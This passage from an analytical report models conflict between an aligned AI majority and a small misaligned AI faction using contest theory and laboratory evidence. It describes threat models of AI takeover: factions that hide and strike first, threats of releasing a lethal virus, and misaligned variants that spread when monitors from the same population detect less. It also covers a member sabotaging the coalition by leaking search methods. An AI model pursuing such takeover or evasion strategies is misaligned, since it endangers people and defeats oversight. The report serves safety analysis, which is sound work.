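The table is calculated from the ratio form. At m = 0.5 the majority would do better to split into blocs, unless m is low because copies of one model keep trying the same ideas. Taylor's proof also requires the groups to choose independently. So an aligned majority running on a single AI model might not get the full benefit of its size.

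### Copying under human control

Wei Dai argued in the comments on Christiano's post that strategy-stealing may fail because an aligned AI has to take orders from people and an unaligned one does not. A *corrigible* AI, meaning one that lets its users correct and redirect it, will also defer to them when they are mistaken. For example, users might not understand a subtle strategy that an unaligned AI is using, and so never ask their own AI to copy it.

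Christiano replied that the orders could be broader than starting a car company. A user could ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, or just to "acquire flexible influence", and the AI could work out how. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. It seemed to Dai that Christiano assumed narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

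Christiano said he meant the preferences that users would have on reflection. The AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources are useful would draw on everything unaligned AIs know. Another commenter was still puzzled, since people would change their minds about many things on reflection, and an AI that followed their reflective preferences might well upset them as they are now. Christiano conceded that nobody has a firm definition of a person's actual preferences.

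The exchange did not settle how much human control would slow an AI down. But a fixed handicap would do a large majority surprisingly little harm. Suppose that human supervision halves the effect of every unit of the majority's effort. At m = 1, an all-in majority would still hold a 1% faction to 2%. A majority that was maximising its income from a common pool would lose 14% of the pool instead of 10%. (Both figures are calculations.)

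Christiano also worried about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Handing resources over is much worse than dropping out of the competition. If people with 10 of the 100 units dropped out, a faction with one unit would hold 1.1% of what remained. If they gave those units to the faction, it would hold 11%.

Other parts of the majority may not want to compete. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that friendly AI may well answer to companies, police forces or governments. Expanding into space could fall outside these organisations' mandates, or their leaders might oppose it. A faction would not have these restrictions.

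### When caring for humans slows growth

A handicap does more damage if it affects growth. In a November 2026 paper, Mohseni supposes that AI systems come in variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. If that share is 20%, the ratio of misaligned to aligned variants rises by 25% every generation. Starting from 1% of the population, misaligned variants would reach half in about 21 generations (calculated from Mohseni's assumptions).

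Aligned variants could match the growth of misaligned ones only by keeping everything for themselves, and then they would no longer be aligned in any sense that matters to humans. The majority therefore has to penalize misalignment instead of copying it. Mohseni shows that misaligned variants spread if and only if the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of detection, is less than the share that aligned variants leave to humans. If that share is 20% and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be at least 40% of a variant's resources to stop the spread.

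If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, which creates a tipping point. Suppose a fully aligned population would detect 80% of misaligned variants, and those caught lose half their resources. By Mohseni's formula, misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. A 1% faction would be far below the tipping point, but only while the majority keeps monitoring and imposing penalties. The model also assumes that misaligned variants cannot fight back when caught.

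### Moves that only one side will make

A faction that hides can strike before anyone has seen its strategy and had a chance to copy it. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the majority to know what the other side is doing. The usual reply to this problem is that strategy-stealing requires only that an equally good strategy exists, and the majority could also strike first. But the majority would have no target if it didn't know it had an enemy.

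A majority also cannot copy some attacks. A faction of AI systems, for example, could threaten to release a lethal virus that would not harm the faction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who finds strategy-stealing a useful idea, accepts that people might have to protect themselves in very unpleasant ways, such as living in a sealed bunker and avoiding exposure to dangerous ideas.

He wrote this in reply to Dai, who had returned to the subject in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Consequentialists judge actions only by their outcomes, so they have no rules against ruthless strategies. Dai describes a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each assigns a value of 3 to its own victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. A assigns 2 to a victory by B, but B assigns 0 to a victory by A.

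A moves first, and can surrender, pass or press a button that has a 60% chance of bringing victory and a 40% chance of bringing disaster. If A passes, B has the same options, and if B passes too, each wins half the time. B would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8, while a 50% chance is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. It surrenders, even though it has the same options as B, because it has more to lose from a disaster.

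The example depends on how much A values B's victory. A surrenders only if that value is more than 1.8, or 60% of the value it places on its own victory. A majority that expected the faction to kill everyone would press the button. The game better describes a race between two countries, or a faction that asks for something the majority could give up.

Greenblatt thinks that once alignment is almost completely solved, the situation is mostly unit-sum for people who care about long-run resources. Dai disagrees, because rivals might burn much of what they have in a race to colonise space. In Dai's model, two players each own half of one galaxy and use part of it to win a share of a second galaxy. The contest uses the ratio form with m = 1, and each player burns half of its holdings. Greenblatt guesses that the real fraction burned would be small, since a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources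 could send out a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed.

In effect they disagree about decisiveness. If m were 0.1 in Dai's model, each player would burn only 5% of its holdings. The model also contains the paradox of power. With m = 1, a player that owned 1% of the first galaxy would burn all of it and win 10% of the second, because the other player would burn only 9% of the galaxy to stop it. (These are calculations from Dai's equations.)

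Some values might make burning resources attractive in itself. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A majority that wanted to use the galaxy for something could copy them only by giving up what it was competing for. Two ordinary rivals could agree not to race, but locusts would have no reason to accept such an agreement.

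Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival has an advantage. He says it would be surprising if no possible set of values had an edge over one's own. The example leaves open whether anyone would build an AI with the values of a locust.

A reader of the talk thought space conflict was about 80% likely to favour the defender, and therefore estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy only about 20% of the future's value on average. The argument is that distances in space are so large that whoever reaches some resources first can hold them with much less effort than an attack would take. One counterargument is that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that, in conflicts between advanced AI systems more generally, the balance between attack and defence is uncertain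 and varies by domain.

Even a defence that required few resources would not help against an attack that destroys everything. The same discussion includes the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy whatever it reached. If a faction with very few resources could trigger it, the faction's power to threaten the majority would barely depend on its share of resources.

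## Tests with human players and evidence on AI agents

The results so far assume that each side works out the level of effort that is best for it and chooses that level. Economists test this assumption by having people, usually students, play the games for money.

### The paradox of power in the laboratory

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) is the main test of the paradox, with 24 experiments and 279 subjects. Subjects played sixteen rounds in pairs. In each round, both players split an endowment between production and fighting, and the ratio form determined how their joint output was divided. Here p was a player's share of that output, not the probability of winning all of it. The twelve treatments differed in how unequal the endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether players kept the same partner or changed partners every round.

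The two values of m are far enough apart to produce every version of the paradox, as well as cases where it doesn't occur. The table shows results calculated from Hirshleifer's equations for two illustrative splits of 100 units, which are not the endowments used in the experiment.

| Starting split | m | Poorer side's effort | Richer side's effort | Poorer side's share of income | Paradox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
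| 40 and 60 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | Strong |
| 20 and 80 | 1 | 20 | 24.7 | 44.7% | Weak |
| 40 and 60 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 50% | Strong |
| 20 and 80 | 4 | 20 | 30.6 | 15.5% | None |

The players broadly behaved as the model predicts. Abbink's survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* reports that the paradox appeared in the treatments where the model predicts it and not in the others. Players also fought harder when m was 4. They generally fought somewhat less than in the equilibrium, but their behavior was much closer to it than to the cooperative outcome, in which both sides fight as little as possible and share a larger output.

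Durham and colleagues thought players might have fought less than predicted because they learned to cooperate. The shortfall was larger when partners stayed together, and larger in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. When one player in a pair fought less than predicted, the other tended to as well.

Poor players also did not put everything into fighting in the treatments where the model predicts they would. Abbink points out that players can miss this prediction only by committing too little. If a player is predicted to commit all 20 of 20 units, any carelessness lowers the average. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that poor players were reluctant to fight.

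A moderately poor player also loses little by making this mistake. In the second row of the table, a player who kept 4 of the 20 units for production would lose only about 6% of its income if the opponent didn't react. A misaligned faction with 1% of the world's resources that held back the same fraction would lose about 18% (both figures are calculated for m = 1). A very small faction therefore has a stronger reason to put everything into fighting than a player with a fifth of the resources.

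### Attackers and defenders

In Durham's experiment each side could take what the other produced. *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter 1997, final version published 2001) tested a game in which only the defender's output can be taken. The defender chooses first how much to spend on fortification, f. The attacker sees this and chooses how much to spend on attack, a. The defender keeps the fraction f/(f + θa) of its output, where θ measures how effective attack is compared with defence.

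This may be closer to the AI case than a common pool is, if the faction runs on servers that the majority cannot find and the majority's economy is exposed.

According to the theory, the attacker does not attack when θ is low, because the defender can make attacking unprofitable. Once θ passes a critical value, the attacker puts everything into attack. At still higher values, it resumes some production because a smaller attack is enough. Anderton and Carter chose one value of θ from each of these three ranges and had fixed pairs play eight times.

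More than half of the outcomes matched the theory exactly, and in the last periods more than two thirds did. Abbink reports that attackers chose their best response 86.3% of the time and defenders 64.8%. Defenders had the harder task because they had to guess what the attacker would do, while attackers could see the defence before responding. Responding to a visible defence was also easier than any task in Durham's experiment. A faction probing the majority's defences would know much less about them than these attackers did.

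Play gets less orderly when experimenters loosen the rules. Abbink describes an experiment by Duffy and Kim in which groups of ten people each chose whether to be a producer or a predator. Most sessions moved towards the equilibrium, but in one there were times when everybody was a predator and nobody produced anything. Powell and Wilson let six people attack each other whenever they liked. Some groups earned 71% of what they could have, and others only 14%.

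### Overspending on a fixed prize

With a fixed prize, people usually fight too much. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that average effort was 72% above the equilibrium in a sample of 30 experiments using the ratio form with m = 1. In the contest over 100 units from the start of this report, each side would then put in 43 units of effort instead of 25 and have a net gain of 7 instead of 25. In some experiments, the average player lost money.

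Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- People enjoy winning. Sheremeta had subjects compete for a prize of nothing, and those who spent money to win it also spent more when there was a real prize.
- People make mistakes.
- People care about doing better than their opponent, and not only about their own earnings.
- People act on impulse. Players who did worse on a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer tended to overspend.

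The first and third explanations fit the contrast with Durham's experiment quite well. A player who receives a share of a pool hasn't won in the way the holder of a winning ticket has. Fighting over a pool also visibly destroys part of it.

Mistakes could also explain some of the contrast. In the common pool with equal endowments of 50, someone choosing at random would commit 25 on average, which is the equilibrium at m = 1 and well below the equilibrium of 40 at m = 4. But mistakes cannot be the main reason, because random bids would rise with the budget, and in the British experiment that varied budgets, the players with the most to spend bid less than those with a third as much.

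Overspending is not universal either. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in a later survey also called *Experimental Research on Contests*, note that it doesn't necessarily appear in all-pay auctions with only two players, though it does with more. It also varies with the feedback that players get and the way the experimenter describes the game. (Contests between groups produce even more of it.)

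In the ratio form, if both sides overspent by 72%, they would waste more without changing their chances of winning. But a small faction that has already committed its whole budget cannot overspend. If the faction has a budget of 5 units and each side has stakes of 100, the faction's chance of winning in equilibrium is 22.4%. That chance would fall to 14.3% if the majority spent 72% more than its best response. The human tendency to overspend would therefore improve the majority's chances but somewhat reduce its income.

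### Why weaker players hold back

Players spend more than the theory predicts, but they still respond to differences between contests much as it predicts. One example is the *discouragement effect*, in which an outmatched side reduces its effort. Sheremeta cites experiments that found this effect in ratio-form contests, all-pay auctions and contests where the best performance wins. Stronger players can also reduce their effort, since they need less to win, but Chowdhury and colleagues report a larger effect on weaker players.

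Experimenters have looked for ways to reduce discouragement, because a firm or a school usually wants more effort. Caps on bids and tie-breaking rules that favour the weaker player both help. A majority facing a hostile faction would want to discourage the faction, so it should be wary of limits on its own effort that might encourage the faction to fight.

Discouragement looks like the reverse of the paradox of power. The difference again comes from what a side gives up when it fights. In the common pool, a weak position makes production less valuable, so a side gives up less by fighting. In a contest over a fixed prize, a player keeps every unit it doesn't spend, so a weak position doesn't reduce what it gives up.

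How a player responds to being weak may also depend on the kind of weakness. A player who gets less from each unit of effort has reason to make less effort, while one who is only short of resources may want to use all of them.

Which result applies to an AI faction therefore depends on its alternatives to fighting. A strong opponent could discourage an AI system from fighting if the system expects to keep its resources by continuing to do useful work, but it could hardly discourage a system that expects to be deleted.

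### AI agents in contests

There is much less evidence on AI agents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. None covered ratio-form contests or all-pay auctions.

*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, September 2026) partly filled the gap. In its experiment, 1,395 people played 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction for 100 points. Two players raised their bids in turn or whenever they liked, the higher bidder won, and both paid what they had bid. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by giving up but only 5 by winning at 105, so bids can exceed the value of the prize. In 14.2% of pairs, the average closing price was above 100.

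Some participants faced another person, and others faced one of two small neural networks (not language models). One network was trained to imitate people and the other to favour the choices that had paid off for them. Facing either network lowered the median closing price by about 9 points, but it also made the two players less likely to reach a truce. Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs and 5.1% of pairs with an AI agent. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the training data, since only 28 of its 206 human pairs had ended this way.

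The way the instructions described the opponent also affected prices, whoever the opponent really was. Telling participants that it was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, and telling them that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Calling it just "an AI" made no detectable difference. If this carried over to a real conflict, people might fight a little less hard after hearing that their opponent was an AI trained to play optimally.

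Language models have played Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side spreads a fixed budget over several battles. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) set 207 strategies from people against 207 from language models. Each strategy divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The top ten strategies all came from people. The models relied on a few standard patterns, and more than a quarter of their strategies were close to an even split, compared with 7% of the human ones.

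The overall averages, calculated here from the published scores, were about 238 points out of a possible 413 for human strategies and about 175 for model strategies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294, so the best models already beat the typical participant when the tournament took place in autumn 2025. Stronger models have since replaced them.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including an all-pay auction and Colonel Blotto. The models behaved much alike in the competitive games and played close to the known solution in several games. The pooled results for the four competitive games do not show whether models overspend in all-pay auctions, as people often do.

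In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is what the prize is worth to the bidder. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that people bid more than this and that most models that deviated bid less. The newer models in Affonso's experiments bid about the right amount. These results suggest that language models don't share the human taste for winning, though they might behave differently in a contest where losers also pay.

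Models differ far more in whether they cooperate. In Affonso's experiments, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperated about 37% of the time in comparable games. Over successive releases, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave four models a choice between attacking and doing nothing, repeated for up to ten periods or until an attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking an idle opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while idle. When two models played without being told how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack, almost always in the first period. With a third player, the figure was 81.3%. When the models were told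 that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. When they could exchange messages, only 42.5% of games did.

Each figure comes from 80 games, and the players chose only whether to attack, not how much to spend. Still, the models' choices changed with the structure of the game in the directions that theories of conflict suggest.

### Students and prompted models as stand-ins

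Students are probably a better guide to the majority's behavior than to the faction's. People would make many of the majority's decisions, and they might be as impulsive and enjoy winning as much as the students did in the experiments. An AI faction could calculate its best level of effort without sixteen rounds of practice, and would have no obvious reason to share the students' reluctance to commit everything.

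The stakes are also very different, since no student in these experiments could lose more than a modest sum. Abbink accepts that an artificial environment may limit how far laboratory results apply elsewhere. The experiments provide their strongest evidence on how behaviour changes with m, the endowments or the type of prize, and much weaker evidence on how much anyone would spend in a fight for survival.

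A language model in an experiment is an imperfect stand-in for an AI faction because it pursues a goal that the prompt has just given it. A misaligned faction would have goals of its own, and a stake that doesn't depend on the wording of an instruction. Chupilkin likewise warns that the models' choices reflect their training data and prompts, and treats the results as a way to explore theories. The changes Affonso found between versions also mean that a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

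Tests that use famous games may also measure memory instead of strategy, because, Teo argues, models can retrieve the solutions from their training data. In a second paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which players contribute to a common fund. People contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, even in the final round, which the instructions had pointed out. These models were fairly small, however. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round of ten and never in the last.

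In the Blotto tournament, the live auction and Chupilkin's attack game, the players also started on equal terms, so none of these studies tests the paradox of power. Durham's game would be easy to run with AI agents, one holding 1 unit and the other 99, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

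## Free-riding inside the larger coalition

Most of the models so far treat the aligned majority as a single player. In practice it would consist of AI companies, cloud providers, governments and many others, and if one of them spent resources to defeat the faction, all would benefit. Each therefore has a reason to leave the spending to the others, which economists call *free-riding*. The strategy-stealing argument does divide the majority into blocs, but it shows only that each bloc could compete as hard as the faction, not that it would choose to.

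*Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) analysed contests between groups of different sizes over a prize that every member of the winning group enjoys. A typical prize would be an airport that several regions want to host. *Effort Levels in Contests* (Baik, 2001, first appeared in 1993) examined how much effort each member makes.

### Only the keenest member pays

Suppose that the coalition's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, X, and that the faction's effort is F. At m = 1, by the same condition as for a single player, a member with stake V keeps adding effort as long as

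V × F / (X + F)² > 1

The member with the largest stake keeps adding effort after the others would stop, and once that member stops, no one else finds another unit of effort worthwhile. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, use this condition to show that only the member with the largest stake in each group makes any effort to win, so the group's total effort is what that member would make alone.

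Take a coalition of nine members with a stake of 100 each, against a unified faction that also has a stake of 100.

| Coalition | Coalition's effort | Faction's effort | Coalition's chance | Coalition's total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as one | 81 | 9 | 90% | 729 |
| Members act separately | 25 | 25 | 50% | 425 |

The figures in this table and the later ones are calculations, not published results. Adding members doesn't raise the coalition's chance of winning. Nine hundred separate members with a stake of 100 each would still spend 25 units in total and win half the time. Concentrating the stakes does help. If one of the nine members had a stake of 400 and the other eight had 62.5 each, the total would still be 900, but the coalition would win 80% of the time.

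A binding agreement to share spending equally would solve the problem. If each of the nine members contributes a ninth of the coalition's spending, each member's payoff is exactly a ninth of the coalition's, so every member wants the coalition to spend 81. But each member would prefer to stay out of the agreement while the others join.

Free-riding hurts the coalition less when the faction has few resources. If the faction can spend only 5 units, its chance of winning is 7.5% against a united coalition and 22.4% against a divided one. In general, if a faction spends its whole budget, dividing the coalition into n equal members multiplies the faction's chance of winning by the square root of n, as long as the coalition has resources to spare.

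Very large stakes further reduce the damage from free-riding. By the earlier calculation from Jones's figures, survival is worth about 118 years of world output to humanity as a whole, so a country with a ninth of the world's people would value its own survival at about 13 years of world output. Nine such countries, acting separately against a faction with 1% of the resources, would commit about 35 of their 99 units. The faction's chance of winning would be 2.8%, compared with 1% if the countries acted together. A company that cared only about its own profits would have a much smaller stake than a country and more reason to leave the fighting to others.

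### When larger groups do better

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". In the example, size neither helps nor hurts. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* reports that a larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one when the prize is a pure public good, which each member can enjoy without leaving less for the others.

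Olson's claim does hold if the members have to divide the prize. If victory is worth 100 in total and each of the nine members gets a ninth, the largest stake in the coalition is 11.1, and the coalition's chance of winning falls to 10%.

So far, every unit of effort has cost the same. Suppose instead that the cost rises with the square of a player's effort, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. Each of the nine members then makes the same effort, x, and the conditions for the best efforts give

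F/X = x/F

Since the coalition's total effort X is 9x, the faction's effort F must be 3x. The coalition therefore exerts three times as much effort as the faction and wins 75% of the time, even though its members act separately. Each member gives up little for its first units of effort, so all nine contribute something.

| Cost of effort rises with | Coalition's chance if each member enjoys the whole prize | Coalition's chance if nine members divide the prize |
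|---|---|---|
| Effort | 50% | 10% |
| Effort to the power 1.5 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Effort squared | 75% | 50% |
| Effort cubed | 81.2% | 67.5% |

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, proved a general result of this kind. If costs rise at least as steeply as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective however much of the prize the members have to divide. A fully divided prize with squared costs is the borderline case, which is why the nine only match the faction there. If costs rise less steeply, larger groups are more effective only if a large enough part of the prize is public, meaning that all members can enjoy it at once. With a cost exponent of 1.5, the nine do better than the faction if more than a quarter of the prize is public.

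AI companies' costs probably do rise in this way. A company can put idle chips to work on defence at little cost, then take chips from low-priority research, and only after that turn away customers. But the calculation also assumes that the faction's costs rise as fast as a single member's. If the faction had as many chips it could easily spare as all nine members together, it would again have an even chance against a divided coalition. Rising costs therefore help the majority because it has more resources it can easily spare, which is a reasonable assumption if the faction is small.

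### Weakest links and best shots

Adding up efforts makes sense for a task such as searching the world's servers for rogue copies, where any member can do part of the work, but it doesn't suit every task. *Axiomatization of Group Contest Success Functions* (Hausken, 2016) calls efforts additive if one active member is enough to give the group a chance, and multiplicative if a single idle member reduces that chance to zero. Economists also study two extremes. In a *weakest-link* contest, only the smallest effort in the group counts. In a *best-shot* contest, only the largest does.

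Keeping rogue copies off commercial servers is close to a weakest-link task, because a faction needs only one careless cloud provider to host them. Developing a reliable test for misalignment is closer to a best-shot task, because once one laboratory has a good test, everyone can use it, and a second-best test adds little.

| Type of task | Coalition's chance, members acting separately | Coalition's chance, acting as one |
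|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 50% | 90% |
| Best shot | 50% | 90% |
| Weakest link | Anything up to 50% | 50% |

Free-riding disappears in the weakest-link case, because a member that cuts its effort weakens the whole coalition. But no member gains by doing more than the others. If all nine members make an effort of 25, none wants to change, but the same is true if all nine make an effort of 1, and then they win only 10% of the time. The outcome depends on what the members expect of each other. Even a united coalition wins only half the time here, because all nine members must each add a unit of effort to raise its strength by one unit.

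A weakest-link coalition also depends on the member with the smallest stake. If one member's stake is 25 and the other stakes are 100, the best the nine can expect is an effort of 4 each and a 20% chance of winning. The other eight would do better to pay for the ninth member's defences. If they paid the full cost of its effort of 25, each of the eight would net about 22 units instead of 16. Large AI companies might similarly benefit from paying for the security of small ones.

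In a best-shot contest, the member with the most at stake may leave the work to someone with less at stake. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) studies this case. Suppose a member with a stake of 100 spends 25 on a test for misalignment, against a faction that also spends 25. A second member has a stake of 200. To improve the coalition's chance, it would have to build a better test from scratch. It would spend about 46 and have a net gain of 84, compared with 100 if it did nothing. If the members' efforts were added together instead, the second member would take over and raise the coalition's chance from 50% to 67%.

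### Dividing the spoils

An alliance may win something that its members then fight over, such as the faction's data centres or a lead in AI. Suppose the prize is worth 900 and the nine members could peacefully take 100 each. If they fight over it, again with m = 1, each spends 89 and gains only 11 overall. A member who expects this fight therefore has a stake of 11 rather than 100 in defeating the faction. The divided coalition's chance of winning then drops from 50% to 10%, and even a coalition that acted as one against the faction would win only half the time.

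Joan Esteban and József Sákovics showed in 2003 that this problem can prevent alliances altogether. In their three-player contests, no two players gain by joining forces against the third if they must then fight each other. Yet alliances are common, a mismatch that Kai Konrad and other contest theorists call the alliance puzzle.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas are less pessimistic about groups in general. In the models they review, forming groups tends to reduce the severity of conflict, even when members later fight each other over the prize. If groups could commit in advance to a rule for sharing the prize, a single coalition of everyone would be best. If they can't, and managing disputes uses some resources, the best arrangement generally does not put everyone in one coalition.

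Whether members of the aligned majority free-ride depends a lot on what they expect after victory. No ally can take away another's survival without starting a new war. But if the winners expect to race each other for control of more powerful AI as soon as they have defeated the faction, each has reason to save its strength. Agreeing before the fight on what happens to the captured resources would remove that reason, if the members believed the agreement would be kept.

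Some members might even prefer that their group lose. Baik and Lee's model includes people who would be harmed if their own group won, such as residents who would live under the new airport's flight path. These people can sabotage their group's effort. In one type of equilibrium, only the keenest supporter in each group is active. In the other, only the member who would be harmed most by winning is active, and that member sabotages the group.

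A company whose main product turned out to be the source of the faction could be in this position. Under Baik and Lee's conditions, the company does nothing if its loss from victory, multiplied by the effectiveness of sabotage relative to honest effort, is less than the stake of the member with the most to gain from victory. If that stake is 100 and a unit of sabotage undoes four units of honest effort, a loss of more than 25 makes sabotage worthwhile. Leaking the coalition's search methods to the faction could easily be that effective.

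### What people do in groups

People free-ride much less than this theory predicts. The best-known evidence is *Inter-group conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (2010), by Klaus Abbink, Jordi Brandts and colleagues. In their experiment, either individuals or groups of four competed in a ratio-form contest with m = 1, and every member of the winning group received the prize. In theory, a group of four should spend the same as one person, but the groups spent substantially more than individuals, who themselves spent more than the equilibrium amount. Towards the end, groups lost 257% of the predicted amount of resources to the conflict. Members differed a lot in how much they contributed.

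In another version, members could see each other's contributions and pay to punish one another. Losses rose to 869% of the predicted amount, and members' contributions became much more alike. In a contest between two groups, punishment mainly makes both sides fight harder, whereas in ordinary public-goods experiments, which have no rival group, it makes people better off because the extra contributions produce something.

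Overspending could help a coalition facing a hostile faction. If the nine separate members overspent by the same factor as the groups without punishment, they would together put in about 64 units instead of 25. The faction's best response would be about 16 units, and the coalition would win 80% of the time, most of the way back to the 90% it would achieve by acting as one. With punishment, the coalition might spend more than 100 units, at which point a faction with a stake of 100 would have no reason to fight.

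In a later experiment on the alliance puzzle, *Brothers in arms* (2013), Changxia Ke, Konrad and Florian Morath also found much less free-riding among allies than theory predicts. But solidarity could quickly disappear once the outside enemy was gone.

Groups may also be quicker to start a fight. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let players choose between a contest and a safe payment slightly larger than the contest was worth on average, so players who cared only about money would never choose to fight. Some players were alone and others were in pairs. Each pair split its costs and prize equally, which made free-riding impossible and kept the expected gain per person the same.

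People chose conflict more often when they would fight as part of a pair. The effect was strongest when the pair had chosen to stay together and when it faced a single opponent. Ke and colleagues attributed this to the enjoyment of fighting alongside others and, in uneven contests, to a mistaken belief that the larger side was stronger. An aligned majority might make the same mistake and start a fight with a faction it could have left alone or bargained with.

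These results count against the prediction that a divided coalition will spend only what its keenest member would. But four students who watch each other's contributions are very different from nine governments with secret budgets, and a government is less likely than a student to spend money for the pleasure of winning. The results are probably a better guide to small alliances whose members can see each other's spending than to the whole aligned majority.

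### Free-riding by AI agents

Members of the coalition may let AI systems decide how much to contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven copies of a language model at a time in a fifteen-round public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. The agents could also join an institution in which members paid to reward or punish each other.

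Four models without extended reasoning never free-rode, which the experimenters defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models often did:

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of choices that were free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
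| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 on average. The o1-mini agents often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. However, the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run, and all these models are now old.

Newer evidence does not show that language models generally free-ride more as a game goes on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a public-goods game than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less, whereas people's contributions usually decline.

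*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game that is closer to collective defence. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. If they fail, they risk losing everything they have left. Four of the five models tested contributed roughly their fair share of 20 units at every level of risk. Human groups in the original version reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

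This result is less reassuring for a coalition than it looks, because the models were not responding much to the danger. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk to protect against. Most contributed far less in the zero-risk case once the instructions said that only their own payoff mattered. So how a company or government words its agents' instructions could determine whether they free-ride. The models also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributed far more than necessary.

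Competition between the members could make matters worse, because whoever contributes least within a group keeps the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated groups of six that tended to copy whichever model had earned more. At a risk of 90%, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups running a model picked at random. In larger populations that mixed freely, copying favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, but a handful of rival AI companies looks more like the small groups.

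AI agents may also be poor at enforcing contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people in the experiment they used for comparison did the reverse. Teo found that the option to punish did not increase cooperation among Qwen 2.5 models of any size. Several of them punished high contributors more than low ones, although the 32-billion-parameter model tended to do the opposite. A coalition that relied on such agents to police its members would lose the benefit of punishment, the mechanism that had the largest effect on human groups.

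### Whether the faction is one player

In all the examples so far, the majority has a free-rider problem and the faction doesn't. This is most plausible if the faction consists of copies of one model that want the same outcome and don't care which copy brings it about. But even copies have conflicting interests if each wants to keep itself running, rather than to see some change in the world, because each then gains by letting another take the risks.

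Different misaligned systems have less reason to cooperate. Suppose that the faction is really four systems, each of which would get a quarter of a prize worth 100. Its largest stake is then 25, and even a divided coalition of nine members with stakes of 100 wins 80% of the time. If the four systems would fight each other over the prize, each has a stake of only about 6, and the coalition wins 94% of the time. If they all want the same thing and would all enjoy it in full, dividing the faction makes no difference. (Alliances among rival factions raise further questions.)

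In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, replacing one member could make a successful group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When a copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, usually because the Qwen copy contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of identical copies could also fail. Six Qwen3-235B copies reached the target in just 2% of games because nearly all of them stopped contributing at the same moment.

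## Hidden strength and incomplete information

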